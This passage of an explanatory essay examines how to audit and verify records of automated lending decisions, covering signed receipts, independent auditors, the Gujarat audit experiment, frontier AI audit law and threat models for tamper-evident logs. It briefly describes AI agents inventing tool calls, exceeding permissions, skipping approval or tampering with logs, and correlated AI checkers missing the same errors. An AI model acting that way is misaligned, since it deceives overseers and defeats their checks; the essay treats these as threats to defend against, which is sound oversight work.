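3. The bureau writes a receipt with the time, the type of action, the result, and hashes of what it received and sent.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, and signs it with the bureau's own key.
5. It publishes the encrypted receipt in a public log that reveals later changes.
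6. The owner uses the token to find the receipt, then verifies the signature and decrypts the contents.

Neither the agent nor the lender has the bureau's signing key, so neither can forge a receipt. By contrast, *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes receipts that the agent's own runtime signs. These can expose a language model that invents a tool call, because the model has no access to the key. But the operator controls the runtime, so it could sign false receipts.

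A Sello receipt is only 467 bytes, and on a laptop the software took about 0.45 milliseconds to create one and 0.28 to verify it. Those times exclude network delays because Figuera tested with a simulated log.

The gaps are more serious than the cost. An agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, so its owner can't distinguish it from an agent that did nothing. A service could conspire with the operator to sign a false receipt. The public log could also return only ten of the twenty receipts it holds, and all ten would verify. Figuera acknowledges these problems and that services have no reason to take part. In May 2026, Figuera reported that none had.

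Sello's design would also have to change for the loan dispute. Sello protects an agent's owner from whoever operates the agent, but the lender is both owner and operator, so the applicant couldn't read the receipts. The bureau could encrypt a second copy to a regulator, or a court could order the lender to decrypt its own copy.

### Who could be the lender's second writer?

A lender deals with several businesses that already keep records for their own purposes. A checker could use these records without the businesses adopting a new protocol, but would need the right to obtain them.

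| Second writer | What its records could show | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau | that the lender requested the applicant's report on 3 March, and what the report contained | whether the lender approved or refused her |
| Payroll company | what one employer paid her | which income figure the lender's system used |
| Supplier of a rented model | the payslip it received and the figure it returned | what the lender did with that figure |
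| Email company | whether the lender asked for her second payslip, and when it sent the refusal | whether the reasons in the letter are true |
| Payment network | which loans the lender paid out | refusals, because no money moves |

The credit bureau is probably the most useful source for checking whether the lender's log is complete. Suppose the bureau lists 1,000 requests from the lender in March, and the lender's log contains 990 applications. Some of the ten missing people may have withdrawn, but the lender would have to account for each of them. The test would still miss anyone whose report the lender requested from another bureau, or whom it turned away before requesting a report.

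The bureau also couldn't reveal that the lender had scored one application twice and logged only the second result, since both runs could use the same report. The supplier of a rented model might have a record of both requests. If the lender runs the model on its own computers, there may be no outside record of either run.

The payment network can't help with the applicant's own refusal. If she claims discrimination, though, its records could confirm that the lender had not left any approved borrowers out of the comparison.

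None of these businesses can see which version of the lending policy the system applied, whether it applied the 40% cap correctly, or whether an underwriter read the file. The lender could deposit a sealed copy of the policy with an outsider in advance. Nobody outside the lender is likely to know how carefully an underwriter read the file, and Zhao notes that even a genuine approval doesn't show what the approver understood.

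To help match records from several businesses, the lender should give each application a reference number and include it in every outside request, since names and dates can be ambiguous. Each extra record exposes more of the applicant's personal data. Zhao recommends that a second writer keep only the fields the decision rule needs and limit who can see them and for how long. The email company might keep the time and type of each message, but not the applicant's payslip.

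### Crash data that only Tesla could produce

A fatal crash in Florida shows how a dispute can depend on evidence that one party controls. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S drove through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 miles an hour while its driver, George McGee, looked for a phone he had dropped. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee said he had been using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla.

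The plaintiffs wanted the *collision snapshot*, a file recording what the car's cameras had detected before the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded this file to Tesla's servers right after the collision and then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did. Tesla told the plaintiffs it didn't have the data.

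In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers recovered the car's control units from the Florida Highway Patrol. A hacker working for the plaintiffs searched a copy of the Autopilot unit's contents and within minutes found the data, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

Tesla denied hiding anything. Its lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" and argued that the snapshot helped Tesla because it showed McGee had time to react. Judge Beth Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to repay the plaintiffs' cost of retrieving it.

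In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% liable and ordered it to pay $243 million. Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial, arguing in part that the court should not have admitted evidence about the data dispute. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Bloom refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court in July to throw out the judgment or reduce the award. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also wants the verdict vacated, lists the appeal as pending; its latest entry is dated 9 July.

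The plaintiffs could test Tesla's answer because the police had kept the car's computer for five years. The police therefore held a second copy of the evidence, but Tesla's software had produced both copies. The copy in the car could prove that the snapshot existed and that Tesla had received it. Confirming what had been on the road would have required an independent source, such as footage from a roadside camera.

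Investigators had faced a similar problem after an earlier fatal Tesla crash. Fortune (2018) reported that the car stored its data in a format only the company could read. The hacker in the Florida case told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

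## Who should do the checking, and what makes a checker disinterested?

The hacker who found the crash data in the Florida case was working for the plaintiffs, so he had a reason to find it. His motive mattered little, because other people could examine the file, and Tesla later said the data had been on its servers. Most findings are harder to confirm. If a checker reports that the lender's decision log agrees with the email company's delivery log, the loan applicant probably can't compare the logs herself, so whether she should believe the report depends partly on who wrote it.

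### Four tests of disinterest

Four questions help to establish whether a checker is disinterested:

- Who selects the checker? A lender with a choice of auditors can pick one known for leniency.
- Who pays? An auditor who lives on the lender's fees has a reason to keep the lender happy.
- Who controls access to the evidence? An honest checker who sees only the files the lender hands over may report exactly what the lender hoped.
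- Who gains from the result? An official who approved the lender's system last year may not want to find a fault in it now.

The table applies these tests to five possible checkers of the loan refusal.

| Checker | Who selects it | Who pays | Who controls access | What it gains from the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's internal audit team | the lender | the lender | the lender | a clean report pleases its employer |
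| An auditor the lender hires | the lender | the lender | the lender, within the contract | a clean report may bring more work |
| A regulator | the law | taxpayers, or a levy on lenders | the law | usually nothing, unless a fault would embarrass it |
| The applicant's expert | the applicant | the applicant | the lender, until a court orders disclosure | a finding against the lender helps the client |
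| A public verification program | anyone who runs it | whoever funded its development | whoever holds the records | nothing, though its author may have a stake |

The regulator is the most disinterested checker of a lender's decision, but it may never open a particular applicant's file. The applicant's expert is as partial as the lender's auditor, but a court knows which side the expert is on and can also hear from the other side.

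Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, consider internal audit teams too dependent on their company to give outsiders credible assurance on their own. These teams are still useful because they know where the records are and can get a fault fixed quickly. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that outside auditors, by contrast, may lack access to critical data.

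Paying a hired auditor a fixed fee helps but doesn't make it disinterested, because it may still expect to lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. The need for access can have a similar effect. Brundage and colleagues describe how AI developers let outside assessors test their models voluntarily and largely on the developers' terms, so an assessor that wants to test the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one.

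Professional codes treat independence as something an auditor either has or lacks. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading it from 0 to 3. On its scale for control of the auditor, a system or team that reviews itself gets 0, another team in the same organisation gets 1, and an outside firm paid by the audited party gets 2. An auditor gets 3 only if a third party appoints and pays it and it has enforceable access.

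They also grade the evidence and the technology that the auditor shares with the audited system, and the lowest of the three grades becomes the grade for the whole audit. They reason that anyone who wants an undeserved clean report needs only one weak point. They acknowledge that a 2 on one scale may not match a 2 on another, so the overall grade is rough. But the same reasoning applies to the four tests. Even if a court appointed the auditor and the state paid, the audit would be worth little if the lender chose which files the auditor saw.

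### Disinterest and competence

An applicant disputing a loan decision needs a checker who is both disinterested and competent. A retired judge might have no stake in the dispute but no idea how to read a model's settings. An engineer from the model's supplier could read them easily, but the supplier may have to pay if the model was at fault. People who meet both requirements are scarce in AI. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff assessing the safety of the most advanced AI systems. Kim and colleagues describe the training and accreditation of AI auditors as still at an early stage.

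Many of the people who understand these systems best also own shares in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. Someone who recently left the company could still advise on a narrow technical question. This seems a reasonable compromise while experts are few. Verma and colleagues warn about a related conflict, where a firm audits a company it also advises. For example, an auditor that helped design a lender's approval process would be checking its own work.

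An AI system can also do the checking, but it may miss errors even if it is disinterested. Suppose the lender's model misread a smudged figure on the applicant's payslip, and the regulator checks the payslip with the same model. The regulator has no stake in the answer, but the model will probably misread the figure again.

Adding more AI checkers helps less than one might expect. If each pair of checkers has a correlation of ρ between their mistakes, then n checkers are worth only

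n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, no number of checkers is worth more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried about two independent votes, which implies a ρ of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring generated text, so the figure for audits could be different.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how many faults an internal audit team would reveal if it checked an AI agent with a second agent from the same model family. They assume the two agents share the cause of 90% of their misses, so the second catches only about a tenth of what the first missed. They also assume the team reports 60% of what it finds. The audit would then reveal 5.9% of the faults of the kinds it could see. They chose both percentages themselves, so the result is only an illustration. It still gives the regulator a good reason to use a different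 model or have a person read the payslip.

### The Gujarat experiment

Evidence on how to pay auditors is scarce, and some of the best comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, because government inspectors seemed unable to enforce pollution limits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator.

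The formal safeguards were strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for a false report, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

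Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random and made four changes there:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
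3. They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, they paid for accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at a sample of those plants too, so Duflo and colleagues could compare the auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups.

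Under the old system, the colleges found 56% of readings within the legal limit, while the auditors reported about 85%, so the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. Many of their figures were suspiciously close to the limit. For particles in chimney gases, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting more honest firms.

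Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The size of the effect depends on a few extremely polluted plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11.

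This experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three together and had too few plants to test each one separately. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it began at every plant in the new system at the same time. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business despite the repeat visits.

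A pollution auditor compares a reading with a numerical limit, and a second visitor can take nearly the same reading with the same equipment, whereas an auditor of the lender may have to judge whether a reason was specific enough, and two honest auditors could disagree. Learning how a lender's AI system works also takes longer than sampling wastewater. When auditors must put that much work into each client, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

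The 80% figure is therefore a poor guide to what the same reform would achieve in lending. The finding about the old system is more useful, because certificates, rotation and the threat of losing a licence are also often proposed for AI auditors. Gujarat had all three, and the reports were still badly wrong while the plants chose and paid the auditors.

### How many cases to recheck

A lender's regulator could copy the repeat visits by rechecking a random sample of files. Suppose it rechecks 20% of cases, chooses each one independently, and always exposes a false record when it rechecks one. A single false record escapes with probability 0.8. The probability that ten all escape is

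0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. The table shows how this changes with the number of false records, the share of files rechecked and the quality of the recheck.

| False records | 20% rechecked, every false one exposed | 20% rechecked, half of false ones exposed | 1% rechecked, every false one exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | under 0.01% | 0.5% | 61% |
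| 300 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 5% |

*Probability that no false record comes to light*

Claude Sonnet 5 caught about half of the altered records in the *Hearsay* experiment, so a 50% exposure rate is realistic if the rechecker can read only the lender's own record. A rechecker who asks the employer what the applicant earned should do much better.

For a lender with a million applications a year, even a 1% sample means rechecking 10,000 files. A sample that size would very probably expose a lender that falsified hundreds of files, but probably not an employee who falsified ten. The lender must not know in advance which files the regulator will draw, and it should anchor its log before the draw so that it can't alter the chosen files before the recheck.

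Sampling deters falsification but does little for an individual applicant. If checkers sample 20% of files, there is an 80% chance that nobody rechecks hers, so she also needs a way to request a check of her own case.

### Verifiers, insurers or inspectors

People argue most fiercely about who should audit *frontier developers*, the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. The disagreements are again about who selects the auditors, who pays them and what they can access.

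*Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, from the nonprofit Fathom, proposes that a government set the safety outcomes it wants and license private expert bodies, called independent verification organisations, to work out how to test for them. Companies could volunteer for testing, and those that passed would earn a seal of approval and perhaps some protection from lawsuits. Fathom argues that legislators lack the expertise to write technical rules, that fixed rules can't keep up with AI, and that competition would reward the safest companies. The government would revoke the licence of any verifier that did not stay independent of the industry.

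The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers would typically choose and pay these verifiers. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026), he compares them to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were under pressure to be lenient because issuers of securities could shop around for a good rating. He does not think licensing solves this. Governments would use verifiers because they lack expertise, and they would need much of that same expertise to tell good verifiers from lenient ones.

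Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk pays for the mistake, so it has a reason to investigate properly and to keep watching after it sells the policy. His main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing body. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who wanted honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned.

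Others doubt that insurers can do this job. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, insurers can't see which models their clients run or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such things. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.

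Weil answers that insurers covered satellite launches before anyone had a record of losses, and that they can charge more when a system is hard to assess. He concedes that the argument fails for extreme catastrophes, which would cost more than any insurer could pay, and wants public oversight of those risks.

Insurance looks more promising for lending than for catastrophes, because wrongful refusals are numerous and each costs a limited amount. The insurer could be a good checker of the lender's system, since it would want to know how often the system misreads payslips before setting a premium. But if the applicant sued, the insurer would be a bad judge of her claim, because it would have to pay if she won.

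Supporters of public oversight point to older industries. An argument published in Fortune (2026) is that Boeing would not decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem could fly, and that drug companies don't have the final say on whether their trial results are good enough. Researcher Deb Raji's earlier plan, described in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), combines public powers with outside experts. A public board would certify auditors and set standards, and a regulator such as the US Federal Trade Commission would give them access to company data. The auditors would have no contract with the company and could represent the people its system affects. Under this plan, the applicant's expert would have much better access but would still be on her side.

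Lending regulators already have examiners and legal powers to see files, so the usual objection to public inspectors, that governments have too few of them, is weaker in lending. These examiners would need to learn about AI, but that is probably easier than giving a private auditor the same powers. Among government bodies that specialise in AI, the UK's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues, and its American counterpart has far fewer resources.

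Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under a public-interest "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since the Enron accounting scandal. They also want to change who pays the auditors. The options they list include insurers, a pool run by a regulator and a levy on the industry, but they don't choose between these because the evidence is thin. A regulator's pool would be closest to what worked in Gujarat, especially if the regulator also assigned the auditors.

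### What Illinois will require

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315), which became law in July 2026. From 2028, a developer must be audited every year if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million.

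The Act does well on one of the four tests and less well on the others:

- The developer selects the auditor, who must have demonstrated competence.
- The developer pays, but may not make the payment depend on the result.
- The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict notes and copies.
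- Neither party may have a financial interest in the other.

The ban on financial interests is clear, but it doesn't remove the auditor's hope of being hired again. The audit provisions don't require anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's work, and they don't limit how many years one auditor can serve the same developer, which Gujarat's old system at least did. But a lead auditor must sign the report, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days, so a careless auditor risks its reputation. Developers may have few auditors to choose from at first, because the requirements for competence and independence are expected to shrink the pool considerably (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

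These audits would not help the loan applicant, because they test whether developers comply with rules on catastrophic risk, not whether individual decisions were right. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A lender that merely uses a frontier model has no audit duty under the Act.

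### When anyone can run the check

A check that anyone can repeat greatly reduces the need for a trusted checker. If a lender publishes a zero-knowledge proof that its sealed policy led it to refuse a loan, the applicant's adviser, a journalist and the regulator can all verify the proof and should get the same answer. Who pays them hardly matters, because others can easily expose anyone who misreports the answer.

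People still have to trust whoever wrote the verification program and decided what it should test. If the same compliance officer specified both the lending system and the verification program, both could contain the same misreading of the policy, and the check would not reveal it. Independent experts can find such faults, but only if the program and the rule it tests are public and the experts examine them.

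A program can also correctly verify the wrong thing. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that hashed the contents of 3,413 public web addresses. It excluded 82 because its software might have read only part of the content, usually because it had stopped at a fixed size limit. The hashes were correct for the parts the software had read. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to show whether the reading was complete, which cases it came from, and what was left out and why.

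Several judgements in the loan case would still need a person:

- whether the formal rule in the program means the same as the lender's written policy;
- whether the payslip is genuine, and which source to believe if the employer's figure differs;
- whether a mismatch between two logs is an innocent fault or a sign of tampering;
- whether the reason in the refusal letter was specific enough to satisfy the law;
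- whether the policy itself was lawful and fair, including its treatment of parental leave, and what the lender owes the applicant if it was not.

AI can help with all of these, for instance by finding similar cases or comparing the program with the policy line by line. Ghanem and Al-Bander would let AI systems gather evidence and suggest explanations, but a named person with the authority to withhold approval would sign the final opinion. Brundage and colleagues cite research that found financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. A signature also gives the applicant someone to question, though it doesn't guarantee that the judgement is correct.

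## Against which threats is the record meant to hold?

If a checker reports that nobody has tampered with the lender's log, the loan applicant needs to know whose tampering the check could have detected. Suppose the log is a hash chain and the lender keeps the only copy. The check will detect an edit by a loan officer who can't change the hashes, because the edit breaks a link in the chain, but it will miss an edit by an administrator who can recompute them. A supplier's claim that the log is "tamper-proof" is therefore uninformative unless the supplier specifies whose tampering it has in mind.

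### The parts of a threat model

*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) defines a threat model as a description of what designers assume an attacker can do, including the attacker's information, computing power and control of the system. The threat model identifies the threats that concern the designers and explicitly rules out others. Designers have to rule some out because an attacker with enough determination and resources can defeat nearly every security system.

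Designers of internet standards generally assume that the attacker controls almost everything between two computers but has not broken into either of them. Under that assumption, encryption can protect a loan application on its way to the lender, but it does not protect against the lender altering the application after it arrives.

A threat model for a decision record needs six parts:

- The adversary is the person or organisation that might falsify the evidence, such as a loan officer who forgot to request a payslip.
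- Access is what the adversary can read, change or control. The officer might be able to edit records but not delete them.
- The time of compromise is when the adversary gained that access or began to misuse it. An officer who edits the record after the complaint has to match a hash that an outsider has held for eighteen months. One who entered a false figure on 3 March doesn't.
- Trusted components are the people, programs and machines that the check relies on, such as the outside body that holds the hashes.
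- The property protected may be integrity, completeness or fidelity.
- Exclusions are the threats that the check doesn't address.

A check also can't rule out attacks that involve a component it trusts. If it relies on the outside body, for example, it can't detect that body helping the lender swap a hash. The lender should state this limit in its threat model.

### Three systems with different adversaries

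Three systems from 2026 all use Merkle trees to protect records of what AI systems do, but their designers had different adversaries in mind.

*Agent Flight Recorder* assumes that at some point an attacker takes over the computer running the agent. The attacker can then edit, delete or reorder earlier entries, or show different versions of the log to different people. The system does not guarantee that entries written after the takeover are true. It protects earlier entries only if at least one of three conditions holds: the public anchors are still available and unaltered, the verifier's keys and any outside monitors are uncompromised, or a copy of the log exists elsewhere. Anchors can show that an entry has changed, but recovering its original contents requires a copy.

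The designers simulated all four attacks on a log of 10,000 events, and the full system detected every one. A hash chain alone missed changes to the last event and every case of conflicting versions. The designers estimated that anchoring every 100 events on a low-cost blockchain network would cost $2.30 for 100,000 events. A lender that wrote one record for each of a million applications a year would fill a batch of 100 in about 53 minutes and pay about $23 a year in fees.

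The applicant's protection depends on when the adversary took control. If an intruder broke in during June, the March record predates the break-in, and its anchor protects it. But if the adversary is the lender itself, it had full control before the log's first entry, so she has no assurance that any entry was true when the system wrote it.

Beshane's signed receipts are meant to withstand crashes, corrupted or missing records, repeated requests, and forgers who sign with a key that the auditor doesn't trust. This protection depends on the policy, the program, the computer's storage and the signing keys being sound, and on the auditor getting the verification key from an independent source. Beshane explicitly excludes an adversary with full control of the machine who replaces the code, keys, logs and verifier settings together. Beshane also excludes someone who restores an older but valid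 copy of the log, and actions that never pass through the system.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that records what AI agents do on a person's own computer. Zhang treats the agents as untrusted and assumes they may try to exceed their permissions, avoid asking for approval, use up a shared budget or tamper with the log. PunkGo is designed to stop or expose such behaviour, provided that its own code, the hardware and the hash function are sound. It does not defend against an adversary with full control of the machine, who could stop the program, edit the stored log and rebuild the Merkle tree. When an agent carries out a task outside PunkGo, the program checks the format of the agent's report but not whether the reported result is true.

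Zhang's exclusion makes sense on a home computer, because the person with full control is the owner, who wants an honest record for herself. On a lender's server, the person with full control works for the party a loan applicant distrusts. The same software could therefore give a home user good evidence and the applicant almost none.

Suppose the lender's administrator, with full control of the machine, rewrites the March record in September. A checker using *Agent Flight Recorder* would detect the change, because an anchor from March exists outside the lender. Beshane's threat model excludes the case where the administrator replaces everything together, although an applicant who had kept her receipt could still challenge the new version. PunkGo would not reveal the change. A buyer who compared only the cryptography would have little reason to expect these differences.

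### Why AIREP's top grade depends on the checker

Abak's proposed AIREP format gives each record one of three grades:

- *Core* means that the record has the required structure and its hash matches its contents. An impostor could invent a whole chain of records that meets this standard.
- *Authenticated* means that, in addition, somebody signed the record with a key that the checker accepts as the lender's and that nobody has revoked. A key that the lender merely names inside the record doesn't count.
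- *Witnessed* means that, in addition, an independent witness has signed a recent statement of the log's length and latest hash, and the log is consistent with it.

No AIREP grade shows that a record is true. If the checker lacks something needed for a test, such as a list of revoked keys, AIREP reports that the test could not be run, and the record keeps the highest grade it has already reached.

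The top grade depends on which witness the checker accepts. Suppose the regulator signed a statement on 31 March that the lender's log held 80,000 records and ended with a certain hash. A checker who accepts that statement can establish that nobody has removed or replaced any of those records since, but the statement doesn't cover later records. If the lender instead offered a statement from its sister company, a checker who accepted that company as independent would award the same grade, although the two companies could easily have agreed to replace the log.

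AIREP tries to prevent this by requiring that the witness have a different identity and key from the lender, and that the checker's own policy accept the witness as independent. Different keys alone aren't enough, because one company can own many. But each checker's policy determines who counts as independent, so two careful checkers may give the same record different grades. A witness could also sign two conflicting statements and show each to a different checker, which Abak acknowledges AIREP can't detect by itself. Anyone who reports that a record is "witnessed" should therefore state who the witness was, when it signed and which record was the latest at that time.

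There is some evidence that the grading rules are clear enough for others to apply. An outside programmer wrote a separate checking program, which agreed with the expected results on 17 of 18 test reports. The one disagreement was over whether to report a signature test as passed or as not run when the key had already been revoked. The programmer had the expected answers from the start, which makes the agreement weaker evidence.

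### A threat table for the lender

*HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating harm caused by groups of AI agents, matches each thing an adversary can do with a requirement and a countermeasure. A lender can do the same for its decision records, but it should also list what would still go undetected.

| Threat | Protection that helps | What the checker must trust | What stays undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
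| Accidental loss | saving each record before answering; backups; comparing the number of requests and records | the storage equipment and the count of requests | a lost request that no other system counted |
| An outsider who breaks in | frequent external anchors; a copy of the log elsewhere | that the intruder has not reached the anchors or the copy | false entries after the break-in that match no outside record; changes made before the next anchor |
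| An administrator | splitting control of the system, the log and the keys between people; external anchors | the other people, and the program that sends the anchors | false entries made before anchoring; actions routed around the log |
| The whole firm | external anchors; receipts for applicants; records from a credit bureau or payroll company | the outsiders who hold the anchors and write the other records | false inputs and missing decisions that no outsider recorded |
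| The model vendor | the lender's own copy of each request and answer; attested hardware; replay on a preserved model | the lender's copy, the chip's manufacturer or the preserved model | a substitute model that gives the same answers, if the lender relies on replay |
| The firm and its checker together | a second checker whom neither of them chose; random rechecks; proofs that anyone can verify | at least one honest outsider with access to the evidence | anything that only the firm and its checker have seen |

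Safeguards against a powerful adversary don't always protect against simpler threats. For example, a lender that deposits hashes with its regulator every night could still lose a record if its system crashes at noon.

The applicant's dispute is with the lender, so she needs protection against the whole firm. The ledger that Dai and colleagues tested doesn't provide this by itself, because it relies on the operator being honest. In Figuera's threat model, the adversary may control both the agent and its operator, but at least one of the outside services that the agent calls must be honest. If the credit bureau, the payroll company and the email company all colluded with the lender, their records could agree with a false log.

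A bank that mainly fears a dishonest trader could reasonably stop at the administrator row for its internal investigations. It would need the next row if a customer or regulator accused the bank itself.

### Rewriting "our AI decisions are fully auditable"

This claim specifies no adversary, period or property, so nobody could show it to be false. Zhao considers a similar claim, "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof". According to Zhao, even a log that matches both an external anchor and a second writer's record can't be shown to be tamper-proof, or to include the events that no second record covers.

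A lender with suitable records could replace its slogan with this:

> For every consumer loan application our system decided in March, we hold a record of the inputs, the outcome, and the versions of the model and lending policy. Every night we deposited the log's latest hash and the number of records with our regulator. A checker who gets these from the regulator can detect any later change to the records they cover, even if our whole firm took part in it. To look for missing applications, the checker can compare our log with the credit bureau's list of our credit report requests. We assume that the regulator's copies are unaltered, the hash function is still secure, and the bureau's list is complete. We do not claim that the decisions were fair, or that a checker can detect false entries made before the nightly deposit or applications we turned away before requesting a credit report.

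The longer claim is more useful to the applicant than the six-word slogan because she can test it. If the regulator has hashes for only 28 of the 31 nights, she can prove the claim is false.

Other writers have also attached limits to claims about AI systems. Brandes describes a model by Brömme in which each claim about an agent's conduct includes a statement of what it does not establish. AIREP requires every record to list what it covers and what it doesn't. But the operator writes these lists, so a checker still has to look for omissions. An applicant's expert checking the lender's claim, for instance, might ask whether anyone could bypass the log.

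### Who should choose the adversary?

Naming the threats can make a system's builders more disciplined about what they claim. An earlier version of Beshane's work described a system that used zero-knowledge proofs, and it reported performance that the released prototype did not reproduce. Beshane removed the proof component, which was unrelated to the system's task, and built a smaller system with claims that others could test. In the newer paper, Beshane concludes that stronger guarantees need "additional mechanisms rather than stronger adjectives".

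A stated threat model also lets a lender compare two suppliers, but whoever writes it can choose an adversary that the product already defeats. The certification of Microsoft's Windows 2000 operating system shows that a respectable certificate may cover only weak threats. According to the validation report that sec-certs reproduces, the evaluators, who finished in October 2002, found that the system met assurance level EAL4 and conformed to a standard set of requirements called the Controlled Access Protection Profile. EAL4 describes how thoroughly evaluators examined the product, not how strong an attacker it can resist. The profile assumed well-managed users who were not hostile, and it covered only accidental or casual attempts to breach security.

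Microsoft wrote in *Administering Windows 2000 Security* that the assurance held only in the defined environment, and only if customers installed, managed and used the system correctly. One assumption was that all connections to peripheral devices were inside access-controlled facilities. The certificate was accurate, but a buyer who saw only "EAL4" would not have known that the certification assumed friendly users. Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, objected that the profile described the level of risk as "moderate", and blamed a tendency towards "grade inflation" among the people who wrote such standards.

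The same certification scheme offers a partial remedy. As O'Reilly's *The Common Criteria* explains, a protection profile groups security requirements into sets that buyers can easily compare. A regulator could write one for lending records and specify the weakest adversary a lender may assume.

The record should at least hold against tampering by the whole firm after it learns of a complaint, because every disputed refusal gives the lender a motive to alter the evidence. Existing rules can be less demanding. The SEC's Rule 17a-4, for example, lets broker-dealers run their own audit trails. Blockchain fees of about $23 a year are not a serious objection to a stricter minimum, but connecting an old lending system to an outside anchor would cost far more.

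A minimum has drawbacks too. Suppliers may do no more than it requires, and the regulator may set it too low, as the Windows profile shows, or too high. Requiring lenders to withstand a foreign government that can break into their chips might drive small lenders out of the market without improving the applicant's evidence. The regulator should therefore consult people who have disputed automated decisions, since they have the best reason to insist that the firm be treated as an adversary. It should specify the adversary and leave the choice of technology to lenders, who could add threats to the list but not remove any.

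Suppliers should report the results for the minimum separately from any extras. When Microsoft and its evaluators added a few policies to the standard profile, they made it harder to compare Windows with its competitors on equal terms, although an expert quoted by The Register (2002) thought they had acted honestly.

### When the threat changes after March

A threat model may become outdated while people still depend on the records it covers. The IETF's *Confidentiality in the Face of Pervasive Surveillance*, for example, used newly disclosed surveillance attacks to expand the capabilities an attacker was assumed to have. A lender can protect new records against a stronger adversary straight away, but the March record has only the protection the lender gave it in March, plus whatever the lender adds before that protection fails.

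Suppose a thief steals the credit bureau's signing key on 10 June and the bureau's revocation takes effect on 12 June. Figuera and Abak would treat the bureau's records differently. Under Figuera's rule, the checker looks at when a public log accepted a receipt and ignores the date inside it:

- A genuine receipt that the log accepted on 3 March stays valid.
- A forgery that reaches the log on 20 June fails, even if the thief dated it 3 March.
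- A forgery that reaches the log on 11 June passes, because the revocation has not yet taken effect.

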